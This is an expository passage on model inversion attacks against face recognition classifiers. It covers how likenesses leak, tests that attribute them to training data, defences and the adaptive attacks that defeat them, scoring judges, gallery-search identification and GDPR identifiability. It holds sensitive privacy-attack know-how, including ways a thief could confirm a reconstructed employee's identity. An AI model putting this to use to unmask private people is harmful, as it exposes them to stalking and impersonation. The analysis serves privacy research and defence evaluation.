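At Ines's firm, the equivalent would be an attacker who trained the generator on badge photographs of employees from another branch, all taken by the same photographer against the same white wall. The attack on Ines's class would then produce a woman in front of a white wall under familiar lighting. This portrait would look much more like a copy of her badge photograph than the one with the hedge, although the generator had supplied the wall and the lighting.

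FFHQ and MetFaces have no identity labels, so comparing labels cannot show whether they share people with the private dataset. FFHQ's photos come from Flickr, where people post pictures of celebrities as well as of their friends. Ho and colleagues do not describe checking whether the same people appear in FFHQ and FaceScrub. MetFaces is unlikely to contain a modern film star, but the ready-made MetFaces generator was first trained on FFHQ.

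A few people appearing in both datasets probably wouldn't matter much to an attack that uses a general-purpose generator, because one photograph among 70,000 has little influence on the generator. PLGMI is more exposed because it uses the target model to score the public pictures, assigns the highest-scoring ones to each target class, and trains the generator to make similar faces for that class. If FFHQ contained a holiday picture of Ines, the door-entry model would probably rank it near the top for her class, and the generator would learn from it as an example of Ines. Although the attack would still harm her privacy by using the stolen model to pick her out of a huge collection of strangers, the likeness would come from her holiday picture.

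FaceScrub and CelebA both consist of celebrity photos, so some people may well appear in both. Comparing labels can't show whether they do, because CelebA identifies people by number and FaceScrub by name. Peng and colleagues got low accuracy with FaceScrub as auxiliary data, which suggests that any shared celebrities didn't help that attack much.

Researchers could use a face recognition network to look for people who appear in both FaceScrub and FFHQ. Comparing each of the 530 FaceScrub celebrities with all 70,000 FFHQ pictures takes about 37 million comparisons. If the network wrongly matched one pair in a million, the researchers would have to remove only about 37 false matches by hand. They would not need to retrain the generator, because they could report the results separately for celebrities without a match.

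### Faces from pretraining

The target model and the evaluation classifier may also have been trained on faces from neither dataset. Most researchers fine-tune a pretrained network on the private photographs. Ho and colleagues report starting their VGG16 and large-image target models from networks trained on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs. They started their IR152 and FaceNet target models from face.evoLVe, a public library of face recognition networks. The library's main networks were trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a web collection of about 100,000 celebrities that may well include people in CelebA.

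In the study by Wen and colleagues, GPT-4o's judgments suggested that pretraining the generator on other people's faces can improve reconstructions. If the pretraining data also included photographs of the target people, some of the likeness could come from those photographs instead of the private training set.

Shared pretraining may also inflate attack accuracy. The evaluation classifier for the small-image experiments comes from face.evoLVe too. In the table of CelebA and FFHQ results, four comparisons use the same attack and generator against all three target models. In all four, the evaluation classifier accepted images from VGG16 least often, while Gemini accepted them most often. VGG16 is the only target model without face.evoLVe pretraining. On average, the classifier accepted 67% of the images from VGG16 and about 75% from the other two models, while Gemini accepted 61% from VGG16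 and 57% from the other two.

This resembles earlier results in which evaluation classifiers gave higher scores to images from similar target models. Shared pretraining may not be the cause, because IR152 also has a similar design to the evaluation classifier. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by training IR152 once from face.evoLVe's pretrained weights and once from scratch.

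### Finding out where a likeness came from

To measure how much the generator contributes, researchers need to show the same judge the starting image and the nearest auxiliary face, alongside the same photographs of the target person, and count how often the judge accepts each one as a match.

The pass rate should be measured for random faces from the generator, for the best samples before optimisation (which the target model has helped to choose), and for the finished reconstructions. If the rates were 5%, 25% and 30%, picking lookalikes would account for 20 of the 25 percentage points of improvement, and optimisation for only 5.

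PLGMI and KEDMI both use the target model's outputs to train the generator, so even a random face from the generator is influenced by the target model. To get a starting point without that influence, researchers would need a second generator trained on the same public images but without those outputs.

Researchers can find the auxiliary face nearest to each reconstruction with a face recognition network that played no part in the attack. If the judge accepts these nearest faces as the target person almost as often as it accepts the reconstructions, the attack has mostly retrieved lookalikes. A reconstruction will have a fairly close neighbour among 70,000 faces by chance alone, so closeness doesn't prove that the generator copied anyone. A better check is to train the generator on only half of the auxiliary faces and apply the same split-half test used for training photographs.

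#### Training the model without the person

The only way to tell how much of the likeness came from the person's private photographs is to change the target model's training data. For Ines, a fuller version of the earlier retraining test could go as follows.

1. Train the door-entry classifier on all 300 employees and attack Ines's class.
2. Replace her photographs with those of a stand-in, a woman of similar age and colouring from outside the firm, and train the classifier again. The stand-in keeps the number of classes the same and gives the attack a label to target.
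3. Attack the stand-in's class with the same auxiliary data, latent codes and selection rule.
4. Show the judge both results in random order, each beside the same photographs of Ines.

If the second attack also produces a face that passes for Ines, her photographs weren't necessary for the likeness. Using a young man as the stand-in would make the test too easy, while using Ines's twin sister would make a leak nearly impossible to detect. Researchers should therefore fix a rule for choosing stand-ins before they run any attacks.

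This comparison closely follows a definition of memorisation by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, which Wen and colleagues restate. For a training procedure $A$, a dataset $D$ and a training example $x_i$ with label $y_i$,

$$\text{mem}(A, D, i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D^{\setminus i})}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

Here $D^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without example $i$, and the probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. If a classifier labels a photograph correctly in 95% of training runs that include it and in 60% of runs that don't, the photograph's memorisation score is 0.35.

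For model inversion, the corresponding quantity removes all the photographs of a person $p$ and replaces the correct label with the judge's verdict:

$$\text{leak}(p) = \Pr\big[\text{pass} \mid D\big] - \Pr\big[\text{pass} \mid D^{\setminus p}\big]$$

In the experiment with Ines, the second probability comes from the model trained on the stand-in.

Suppose researchers do this for all 300 employees, with one reconstruction each way. 
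They find that 40% of the reconstructions pass with the person in the training set and 30% pass without the person. If they reported only the first figure, they would say that the attack succeeds on 120 people. But 90 reconstructions pass without the person in the training set, so the private photographs account for a net gain of 30 people, or 10 percentage points.

The net gain doesn't show who those 30 people are. It could come from 60 employees who pass only when their photographs are in the training set and 30 who pass only when they aren't. In that case, the 95% interval for the gain would be about 4 to 16 points. Repeating the training and the attack several times for each person would show whose likeness depends on having their photographs in the training set.

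Subtracting the two rates largely cancels out a judge's false acceptances, provided the judge makes them equally often in both conditions. Leniency still shrinks the difference, however. With Gemini's pooled error rates, a true gain of about 14 points would appear as 10. With raters who accept 90% of true likenesses and 60% of wrong faces, the same gain would appear as only about 4.

Removing all twelve of Ines's photographs tests for class-level likeness. To test for sample-level recovery, researchers would remove just one and check whether reconstructions of her became less similar to it. The classifier would still learn her general appearance from the other eleven, so removing one photograph might have no visible effect even if the classifier leaked that appearance very clearly.

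Testing 300 people one at a time would take 300 extra training runs. Training ten classifiers, each with stand-ins for a random half of the employees, would take much less computation. Each person would then be in about five of the ten training sets. None of the classifiers should start from a network that has already learned from photographs of these people, or removing them from the private set wouldn't remove them from the model. For PLGMI and KEDMI, the researchers would also have to retrain the generator for each classifier. Otherwise, what the first classifier had learned about Ines could reach the second attack through the generator.

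## What a poor reconstruction says about a defence

A defence against model inversion usually changes how the owner trains the classifier, to make attacks fail without reducing accuracy much. Papers that propose a defence often print the failed reconstructions as evidence. *Trap-MID* (Liu and Chen, 2024) points out that the faces recovered from its defended model have the wrong skin tone, hairstyle or sex. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023) prints images that the attack itself selected when tested against a defence called negative label smoothing, and describes the results as misleading.

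Poor reconstructions show only that one attack failed. If an attack recovers a likeness that came from the model, the model must have leaked it. But a failed attack doesn't prove that the model leaks nothing, because a different attack might succeed.

Suppose Ines's firm retrains its door-entry classifier with a defence, and attack accuracy drops from 80% to 15%. Any of three causes, or a mixture of them, could explain the drop.

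| Cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The attack's search went wrong | Attack the same classifier in a different way and see whether the likeness appears |
| The judge missed a likeness | Show the same images to other judges |
| The classifier holds less about how people look | Try both of the above and keep failing |

A defence's designer hopes for the last cause, but it is the hardest to establish because the evidence for it consists of failed reconstructions. The defended classifier must still contain some information about Ines, or it couldn't recognise her and open the door. Liu and Chen themselves say that a useful face recogniser inevitably learns people's distinguishing features.

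### An attack that stops too early

Negative label smoothing changes the scores a network is trained to produce. With three possible labels, the usual training targets are 1 for the correct label and 0 for the other two. Negative smoothing might change them to 1.2, −0.1 and −0.1. No probability can reach 1.2 or fall below 0, so training keeps pushing the network towards extreme confidence.

Struppek and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small network that sorts points on a plane into three classes. Their simple attack takes a point from one class and moves it until the network is more than 95% confident that it belongs to another. With ordinary training, the attack took 763 steps and ended 3.23 units from the nearest training point. With positive smoothing, which makes the targets less extreme, it took 3,113 steps and ended 0.65 units away. With negative smoothing, it stopped after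 53 steps, close to the border between the classes and far from the training data.

On FaceScrub, negative label smoothing cut the attack accuracy of *Plug & Play Attacks* from 94.3% to 14.3%. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 94.9% to 91.5%.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang and colleagues show that face classifiers can stop an attack early in the same way. They studied negative label smoothing, BiDO and MIDRE. BiDO penalises statistical dependence between the input pictures and the network's internal features, and MIDRE blanks out random parts of the training photographs. All three defences made the classifier more confident about strangers' faces, raising its average top confidence from 0.42 without a defence to 0.60 with BiDO, 0.88 with MIDRE and 0.90 with negative label smoothing.

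At each step of an attack, the classifier's confidence in the target class was recorded, along with the FaceNet distance from the reconstruction to the nearest private photograph. Against the undefended classifier, confidence rose gradually as the distance fell, so higher confidence meant a closer likeness. Against a defended one, confidence approached its maximum early while the distance hardly changed. The gradient then shrank, leaving little to guide the search. An attack on Ines's class would start from a stranger's face, and the classifier would soon be so confident it was Ines that the attack could barely raise that confidence further.

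Among eight versions of each defence, trained at different strengths, those that were more confident about strangers had lower attack accuracy, with correlations between −0.91 and −0.96. The correlation alone doesn't show that the confidence stops the attack, since a stronger defence could both raise confidence and remove information.

### The temperature test

To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues changed the confidence without retraining the classifier. A classifier turns its raw scores $o_k$ into probabilities, and a constant $\tau$, called the temperature, can make those probabilities more or less extreme:

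$$p_k = \frac{e^{o_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{o_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose there are only two labels, and Ines's raw score is 8 points higher than Boris's. At a temperature of 1, the probability for Ines is 0.9997. At a temperature of 8, it is 0.73. Ines still has the higher score, so the predicted label stays the same. This is true for every picture at any positive temperature.

Raising the temperature of a defended classifier from 4 to 35 lowered its average confidence about strangers from 0.90 to 0.37 and raised attack accuracy from 29% to 84%. (The paper's introduction gives the starting accuracy as 24%.) Conversely, making an undefended classifier's probabilities more extreme raised its confidence about strangers from 0.38 to 0.94 and cut attack accuracy from 90% to 56%.

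Dividing all the scores by 35 can't add information about anyone's face. An attacker who has the weights could do the same division, so whatever the attack recovered at the higher temperature was already available from the defended classifier. This is much better evidence than the correlations are that the defence hid information rather than removing it.

It is less certain that the higher temperature helped by keeping the search going. The attack they used selects its starting faces and final images by confidence, but the search between those stages follows normalised raw scores. If the normalisation divides the scores by their overall size, it cancels the temperature. The improvement would then come from better selection, since a model that is nearly certain about almost every face gives the attack little basis for choosing among them.

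Overconfidence also doesn't explain all of the protection. At the highest temperature, the defended classifier was slightly less confident about strangers than the undefended one, but attack accuracy was still lower, at 84% compared with 90%. BiDO+, a later version of BiDO, lowers confidence about strangers to 0.22, but attack accuracy rises only from 49.4% to 52.4%.

The overconfidence also makes it harder to reject strangers. Suppose a door opens when the classifier's top confidence passes a threshold, and the owner sets that threshold to admit 95% of employees' photographs. In the FaceScrub test, a threshold set this way accepted 19% of strangers' photographs when the classifier had no defence and 98% when it had negative smoothing.

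### A trapdoor in the classifier

Trap-MID misleads the attack without making the classifier overconfident about ordinary strangers. During training, the owner blends a faint pattern into some pictures, using a different pattern for each label, and teaches the network to label any picture containing Ines's pattern as Ines. An attack on her class can then raise the score by reproducing the pattern instead of her face. Liu and Chen detected the planted patterns in 79% of the images that PLGMI recovered.

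Trap-MID's own results show that the likenesses were still recoverable. Against classifiers trained on CelebA, the defence cut KEDMI's accuracy from 56.5% to 9.2%, but the LOMMA version of KEDMI fell only from 79.5% to 61.3%. LOMMA also uses substitute networks trained to imitate the target model's outputs on ordinary pictures. These pictures don't contain the planted patterns, so the substitutes are unlikely to learn the trapdoor.

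The printed faces with the wrong hair or sex came from PLGMI, which reached only 6.2% accuracy against Trap-MID. A figure made with LOMMA's images would probably have given a very different impression of the same defence.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

Smith and colleagues tested this problem more widely, comparing 13 training conditions across two datasets, FaceScrub and CelebA, and two network architectures. The conditions were nine defences, an undefended classifier, two strengths of adversarial training, and MixUp, which trains on blends of two photographs and blends their labels to match. For each classifier, they kept the weights and the generator fixed and compared the standard attack with two versions in which they had modified the search.

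With the ResNet-152 architecture, the best modified attack beat the standard one in 25 of 26 cases. The table shows some of the FaceScrub results. The value after each arrow is the best from any version of the attack. TL-DMI is a transfer-learning defence that fine-tunes only the later layers of a pretrained network on the private photographs. RoLSS removes some of the connections that let signals skip layers.

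| Target model | Attack accuracy | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% → 96.9% | 0.806 → 0.712 |
| Negative label smoothing | 10.5% → 69.2% | 1.217 → 0.796 |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% → 87.3% | 0.980 → 0.777 |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% → 45.9% | 1.088 → 0.954 |
| RoLSS | 47.4% → 63.1% | 0.858 → 0.832 |
| MixUp | 48.8% → 90.6% | 0.932 → 0.725 |
| AT-AT | 5.8% → 5.8% | 1.225 → 1.225 |

Most of the apparent protection from negative smoothing came from the failure of the standard attack. The attack didn't use FaceNet, so the shorter FaceNet distance suggests that the reconstructed faces really improved. The score from the adversarially trained evaluation classifier also rose, from 6.9% to 47.6%.

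Before these results, three groups had used the same attack on the same architecture and measured accuracies of 14.3%, 16.0% and 10.5% on FaceScrub. Their agreement showed only that this attack failed consistently, although it had made the low accuracy look well established.

The undefended classifier also leaks more under the modified attack, so a fair comparison has to use the better attack on both classifiers. Smith and colleagues correctly note that Trap-MID under the modified attack leaks more than the undefended classifier does under the standard one, but this comparison overstates the defence's failure. With the best attack on each, Trap-MID is still 9.6 percentage points better than no defence, down from 42.2. The advantage of negative smoothing shrinks from 71.8 points to 27.7, and that of RoLSS hardly changes, from 34.9 to 33.8. Among the eight defences other than AT-AT, negative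 smoothing falls from first place to fifth, and TL-DMI becomes the best.

The results vary with the dataset. On CelebA with ResNet-152, the modified attacks raised accuracy from 45.9% to 69.5% against the undefended classifier but only from 34.0% to 35.9% against negative smoothing, so the defence looked better after the attacks improved. Similar changes to another attack, IF-GMI, helped against only three of the 13 FaceScrub classifiers, though they raised its accuracy against negative smoothing from 8.7% to 53.2%.

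A higher score also doesn't always mean a better likeness. Against the CelebA classifier with milder adversarial training, one modified attack raised accuracy on the standard evaluation classifier from 41.5% to 56.9%. But the FaceNet distance worsened from 0.822 to 0.863, and the adversarially trained evaluation classifier's score fell from 71.3% to 67.1%. The higher accuracy may not reflect any visible improvement in the reconstructions.

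Researchers can miss a weakness in a defence even when they adapt the attack, so a defence that withstands a few modified attacks may still fail against another. According to Smith and colleagues, the designers of negative smoothing had tried two of the relevant changes to the attack separately but never together.

This matters for Mixup, the alternative that *Confidently Wrong* recommends. Zhang and colleagues found that it cut attack accuracy on FaceScrub from 85.9% to 10.9% without making the classifier overconfident about strangers, but they didn't adapt the existing attacks they used to Mixup. The Mixup classifier in the table used milder blending, so its rise to 90.6% doesn't directly refute their result, but it is a good reason to test the stronger version before relying on it.

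### Whether the classifier holds less

Some defences aim to reduce how much the network's internal features depend on the training pictures. Torp and colleagues measured this dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is zero when two quantities are statistically independent and grows as they become more dependent. Across four stages of the network, HSIC ranged from 71.7 to 72.7 with no defence, 71.6 to 73.6 with negative smoothing, and 71.7 to 72.9 with TL-DMI. BiDO's values were slightly higher than the undefended network's, even though BiDO is trained with a penalty on this dependence.

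They then retrained BiDO with a different weight on the penalty, which brought HSIC below 10 at three of the four stages. Attack accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 78.0% for ordinary BiDO, so lowering HSIC didn't make the attack less accurate. But HSIC covers everything in a picture, including lighting and background, and two networks with similar values may hold different information about faces.

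AT-AT is the best candidate for a classifier with little visible information to recover. Its training favours patterns that people can't see, and neither the modified attacks nor IF-GMI got above 7.1% on FaceScrub with ResNet-152. The classifier still recognised 94.1% of ordinary test photographs, but deliberate changes of at most one hundred-thousandth of the brightness range, far too small to notice, cut that to 11.9%. Even here, the claim that the classifier holds less visible information depends on the attacks having failed.

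A classifier can also leak less about its training images because it has learned less. On CelebA, a variant of RoLSS kept attack accuracy below 5% even under the modified attacks, but the defended classifier recognised only 42.8% of test photographs, compared with 84.5% for the undefended one.

Smith and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't require a successful attack. Using 16 classifiers, they fitted a formula that predicts attack accuracy from a classifier's ordinary accuracy and its resistance to small adversarial changes, then tested it on 32 others. The fit, measured by a pseudo-$R^2$ for which 1 is perfect, was 0.60 with the standard attack and 0.66 with the best attack on each classifier. Also switching to the adversarially trained evaluation classifier raised it to 0.74, but that classifier may be biased towards target models trained the same way. If tests of a defence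 find low leakage where the formula predicts high leakage, the attack is worth re-examining. The formula doesn't measure how much a classifier holds about a particular person.

### The judge changes the ranking

Ho and colleagues used the standard attack to test four defences on a ResNet-101 trained on FaceScrub. They scored the same images with the evaluation classifier and with Gemini. TTS is a version of RoLSS that trains the complete network before removing the connections. The last column gives the share of Gemini-accepted images that the classifier rejected.

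| Defence | Classifier accepts | Gemini accepts | Gemini's acceptances that the classifier rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.69% | 28.68% | 10% |
| RoLSS | 43.47% | 19.46% | 45% |
| TTS | 42.52% | 18.44% | 44% |
| Transfer learning | 34.17% | 25.09% | 57% |
| Negative label smoothing | 16.56% | 10.54% | 69% |

Transfer learning cuts successful reconstructions by 60% by the classifier's count, but by only about 13% by Gemini's. It does better than RoLSS on the first measure and worse on the second. Each percentage is based on 4,240 images, eight for each of 530 people. The 5.6-point gap between transfer learning and RoLSS under Gemini is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, even if all eight images of each person succeeded or failed together. The one-point gap between RoLSS and TTS is too small to rank them.

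Ho and colleagues suggest that transfer learning makes the target model less similar to the evaluation classifier. The target model keeps its early layers from pretraining, while the evaluation classifier adjusts all of its layers to the private photographs. Patterns that raise the score on one network would then be less likely to raise it on the other. Attack accuracy could fall sharply even if the reconstructed faces resembled the targets almost as closely as before.

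The classifier also seems to miss more likenesses when the target model has a defence (last column). With transfer learning, Gemini accepted and the classifier rejected about 14% of all reconstructions, compared with 3% without a defence. Some of these may be errors by Gemini, which often accepts faces that people reject.

FaceNet's ranking is closer to the classifier's. In the ResNet-152 experiments by Smith and colleagues, the standard attack's images were much further from the real photographs with transfer learning (1.088) than with RoLSS (0.858). These experiments used a different target model, so they don't settle the ranking for ResNet-101, but they are a reason not to assume Gemini's order is correct.

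Struppek and colleagues trained a new classifier on the reconstructions alone and counted how many of the real training photographs it recognised. With reconstructions from an undefended model, it recognised 61.2%. BiDO cut attack accuracy from 94.3% to 45.4%, but a classifier trained on reconstructions from the defended model still recognised 59.3% of the photographs. The reconstructions apparently still contained much of what distinguishes one person from another, even when the evaluation classifier misidentified them. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) recommends combining several measures because no single measure is enough to establish that an inversion succeeded.

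In the Gemini comparison, both judges ranked negative smoothing first. The images they judged came from the standard attack, which fails badly against that defence on FaceScrub, so adding more judges can't show what a better attack would have recovered.

### Overestimated and underestimated leakage

Ho and colleagues say the field overestimates leakage, while Smith and colleagues say the field underestimates it. These claims mostly answer different questions. Ho and colleagues ask how many images in a fixed set show the target person, whereas Smith and colleagues ask whether a better attack on the same target model would produce better images.

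Suppose the standard attack makes one reconstruction for each of the 300 employees at Ines's firm, the evaluation classifier accepts 150, and colleagues recognise the right person in only 60. The score then overstates what those images reveal. If a better attack produces 200 recognisable faces from the same weights, the score is also too low as an estimate of what a thief could obtain.

Smith and colleagues partly addressed the first question when they rescored the same images with an adversarially trained classifier. The scores rose for some target models and fell for others, so the standard classifier may be too strict in some cases and too generous in others.

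Each group's broadest conclusion goes beyond what its experiment shows. Ho and colleagues write in their supplement that the amount of leaked information is "considerably less than previously assumed". Their results support this for the images they judged, but not for everything an attacker could extract from the models. Smith and colleagues report that classifiers on FaceScrub leak up to 6.59 times as much as standard tests suggest. That figure compares two attack accuracies from the standard evaluation classifier, so it isn't a ratio of recognisable faces.

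To put the two sets of results on the same scale, people and Gemini would have to judge the images from the modified attacks. Smith and colleagues targeted 100 people for each classifier. For all 13 FaceScrub classifiers with the ResNet-152 architecture, judging one reconstruction of each person from the standard attack and one from the modified attack would take 2,600 Gemini queries and cost about 75 cents.

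## From resemblance to identifying a person

A reconstruction can look very much like Ines without helping anyone find her. Researchers use "recognised" for three different tasks, and whether the reconstruction helps depends on which one they mean. In closed-list choice, the judge picks the best fit from a fixed list of people and can't answer "nobody". In matching, which engineers call verification, the judge decides whether two images show the same person. In gallery search, the judge searches a large collection of photographs that may not include the person.

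The evaluation classifier gives every FaceScrub reconstruction one of 530 names, so attack accuracy measures how well reconstructions can be matched to names on a fixed list. A thief who has the firm's staff page has a similar task with 300 names, but one who has only the picture must search a gallery of faces, which is much harder.

### Nine bits or thirty-three

The difference is easiest to see in bits. An answer that halves the number of candidates gives one bit of information, so picking one person from $N$ equally likely people takes $\log_2 N$ bits. That is about 8 bits for the firm, 9 for FaceScrub and 33 for the world's roughly eight billion people.

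The 24-bit difference between FaceScrub and the world means that a description with just enough detail to single out one person in 530 would fit about 15 million people worldwide. A good reconstruction may carry far more than 9 bits, but a test with 530 names can't show it.

Broad features could supply most of those 9 bits. Sorting people into 120 types by sex, age band, hair colour and skin tone, as in the earlier example, provides up to 7 bits.

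The thief may also know things that aren't in the picture. If the stolen model came from a firm whose staff live in a city of 500,000 people, that fact supplies 14 of the 33 bits, and the picture has to supply the other 19.

### Thresholds and false matches

A system that matches faces computes an embedding for each image, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and declares a match if they point in similar enough directions:

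$$\frac{z_1 \cdot z_2}{\lVert z_1 \rVert \, \lVert z_2 \rVert} \geq \tau$$

Raising the threshold $\tau$ lowers the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that pass, but makes the system miss more pairs that show the same person. Researchers often choose the threshold at which the two error rates are equal. Searching a large gallery requires a much stricter threshold, because every extra face adds another chance of a false match.

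Suppose a search service holds 10 million faces and its false match rate is one in 100,000. A search for Ines then returns about 100 wrong people, plus Ines if she is in the gallery and her photograph matches.

| Gallery | Wrong candidates at 1 in 100,000 | Wrong candidates at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 employees | 0.003 | 3 |
| 100,000 people | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10 million people | 100 | 100,000 |

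If there is a 50% chance that Ines is in the large gallery, and an 80% chance that the reconstruction matches her photograph if she is, a randomly chosen candidate from the stricter search has about a 0.4% chance of being her. Most services rank their candidates, which would help a lot if the search used a real photograph. But if the reconstruction gets her jaw slightly wrong, her photograph still has to match it better than those of ten million strangers to rank first.

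### Trying the images on other systems

As with classifiers, the system under attack is unreliable for evaluating the result, so a more demanding test is to run the image through systems that were not used in the attack. *DiffMI* does this with images reconstructed from stored embeddings by a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step.

The experiments cover two standard recognition systems, FaceNet and ArcFace, and two designed to resist inversion, DCTDP and PartialFace. The table gives results for 100 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public collection of named faces. Each figure is the share of comparisons between a reconstruction and the person's other photographs that passed the threshold. The average in the fourth column excludes the attacked system.

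| System attacked | Matches on that system | Reported average over all four | Average over the other three | Lowest of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 98.6% | 74.5% | 66.5% | 59.9% |
| ArcFace | 99.6% | 94.7% | 93.1% | 91.0% |
| DCTDP | 99.4% | 92.9% | 90.7% | 86.3% |
| PartialFace | 98.8% | 84.4% | 79.6% | 75.4% |

The published average match rates are somewhat inflated because they include the system that the attack optimised against. Even without that system, the rates are far above those for randomly generated faces, which matched the LFW photographs in 0.91% of comparisons on FaceNet, 0.09% on DCTDP and 0.06% on ArcFace.

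A cruder attack on ArcFace shows why testing on the other systems matters. It searched the diffusion model's latent codes directly, without *DiffMI*'s selection of starting points or its stopping rule. It did as well as *DiffMI* on ArcFace itself, where 99.6% of comparisons passed. On the other three systems, only 61% to 75% passed, and the attack's images had severe visual flaws.

These match rates are weak evidence of how well a reconstruction would identify someone in a gallery search, because *DiffMI* sets each threshold near the equal error rate. At its threshold, ArcFace accepted 99.62% of genuine LFW pairs. If it accepted strangers as often as it rejected genuine pairs, 0.38% of the time, a search of 10 million people would often return the right person, but also 38,000 wrong ones. Even at the 0.06% rate measured for random generated faces, it would return 6,000 wrong people.

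The rates also don't carry over to attacks on classifiers. An embedding describes one particular face in detail, whereas Ines's class in the door-entry model only has to separate her from 299 colleagues. Studies of classifiers, such as those by Smith and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues, more often report an average FaceNet distance. We can't work out from an average how many reconstructions would pass a threshold, because the same average could result from half of them being excellent and half hopeless, or from all of them falling just short.

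*DiffMI* also includes a small study with ten people, using images from the attack on PartialFace. When asked whether a reconstruction and the target showed the same person, participants were right 71.5% of the time on LFW. When asked to pick the target from three people, with two photographs of each, they were right 80.5% of the time on LFW and 81.0% on CelebA. The wrong options were fairly similar faces, which makes this a better test than using random ones. Guessing alone would get a third right, so 80.5% is what we'd expect if participants knew the answer 71% of the time and guessed otherwise. A choice among three people gives at most 1.6 bits of information about the target's identity.

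### What a match on another system is worth

The best argument for this test is that it measures a harm directly. If a reconstruction of Ines opens her bank's app, it harms her even if none of her friends would recognise the picture. *DiffMI* counts an image as a privacy breach if systems recognise it as the same person, even if the visual details differ. This is a reasonable test for impersonation as long as the system has no other check, such as one for a live face, but it is a less convincing test of whether the image reveals what Ines looks like.

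One of the rival attacks produced the blurriest pictures in the *DiffMI* comparison, at 112 × 112 pixels, yet an average of 93.6% of comparisons passed on the three systems it hadn't attacked. A blurry picture can still be a good likeness, since people can recognise a friend in a very coarse image. But the networks may also be responding to something that people wouldn't use to recognise a face.

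Recognition systems can share errors if they were trained on similar photographs in similar ways. Suppose three systems each wrongly match 1% of strangers. If their errors were independent, all three would wrongly match the same stranger about once in a million comparisons, or about ten times in a gallery of 10 million. If they all made the same errors, they would all wrongly match the same 100,000 people, and a fourth similar system would rule out few of them.

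Because the evaluation classifiers discussed earlier disagreed, a good test would include systems with different training data as well as different designs, at the thresholds their operators use. It would also need decoys, because a false match rate measured on ordinary photographs may not hold for generated faces. In *DiffMI*, random faces from a generator trained on CelebA pictures matched CelebA people on FaceNet 4.5% of the time, about five times the rate for people in LFW.

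### What the attacker has

A researcher can compare each reconstruction with the target's real photographs and count the matches. The attacker has to decide which faces to trust without those photographs. If Gemini's 28% acceptance rate for the attack on FaceScrub were exactly right and held at the firm, 84 of 300 reconstructions would show the right employee. The attacker would have no obvious way to tell which 84, because the target model assigns high confidence to nearly all 300.

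The thief could run the attack again with another generator and see whether the same woman appears. A match would be encouraging, though both generators may give the classifier the same wrong answer. A gallery search is a better check if the thief has other information about the candidates. If 1% of the people in the gallery live near the firm, filtering by address cuts the 100 wrong candidates for Ines to about one. If Ines, the other remaining candidate, lists the firm as her employer, the thief can be fairly sure.

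The label matters just as much. If Ines's class carries her name, the label already identifies her, and the attack adds her appearance. An attacker may be able to find photos of most employees online in a few minutes anyway. But revealing a person's appearance could matter a great deal to someone who avoids being photographed, such as a witness or a person hiding from a violent former partner. It matters least for the celebrities in FaceScrub and CelebA, whose appearance is already public.

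If her class is labelled only as number 147, the thief has to identify her from the picture. If 147 is also her staff number and appears on her invoices, the thief can identify her from the label. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* considers an attacker who doesn't know what the classes mean. It uses a model that reads images and text to describe the reconstructions, then infers the labels from the descriptions. The experiments use objects and vehicles, where a description such as "a tank" may be enough to give the label. For class 147, the same method would probably produce "a woman of about fifty with a grey fringe", which tells the thief what type of person she is but not her name.

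### An acquaintance, a stranger and a search engine

Acquaintances are best placed to identify a person from a poor picture. One of Ines's colleagues already knows the faces of the likely candidates and may recognise her despite a blurred nose and the wrong background, without needing a gallery or threshold. Ines is therefore at risk if the colleague merely sees the picture, which could happen if the thief works at the firm or posts the images online.

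A stranger needs photos to compare the reconstruction with, such as those on the staff page. Even then, people make many mistakes when matching unfamiliar faces, so choosing among the three candidates may be little better than guessing.

A search engine for faces can compare the picture with millions of people whom the thief has never heard of. It is also the strictest of the three, because the picture has to score above the system's threshold and higher than every accidental lookalike. The search could miss a reconstruction that every colleague would recognise, yet succeed with an image that the network matches to Ines even though it doesn't look much like her.

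### When the law counts someone as identifiable

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and available technology. If a trained model is itself personal data, its owner needs a legal basis to share it, and the people in the training set may have rights over it.

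Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018), in *Algorithms that remember*, argue that a model vulnerable to inversion may well meet this definition. They compare it to pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces each name and a separate key links the codes back to people. EU law still treats such data as personal. In their analogy, the model is the coded dataset, and a second dataset about some of the same people is the key. For the door-entry model, the staff page could be that key. They add, citing the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *Breyer*, that one party needn't hold both the model and the key.

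Part of their evidence is the 95% success rate in the line-ups of Fredrikson and colleagues. Each line-up had only six possible answers, so a correct choice provided at most 2.6 bits of information. Finding a stranger in a gallery is much harder, but the law may not require that.

The draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU body of national data protection authorities, define identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that they can be treated differently. This doesn't require a name. In one of the board's examples, the description "the person in a black suit who is also walking a dog" identifies the only such person on a street. By this standard, picking Ines out of 300 colleagues could count as identifying her if the attacker has the means to do it.

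Whether someone is identifiable can depend on who holds the data, a point for which the draft relies on the Court's 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB*. The firm knows that class 147 is Ines, so she is identifiable to the firm. A recipient who has only the weights and no realistic way to link a face to a person might be in a different position. But the board lists colleagues, friends, rogue employees and criminals among the people who may matter, and someone can be indirectly identifiable if a holder is likely to pass the data to others who could identify them. In another example, a research institute with tight security can leave out friends and relatives because they are extremely unlikely to receive the data. Ines's firm would have a harder time arguing that her colleagues will never see a picture taken from a stolen model.

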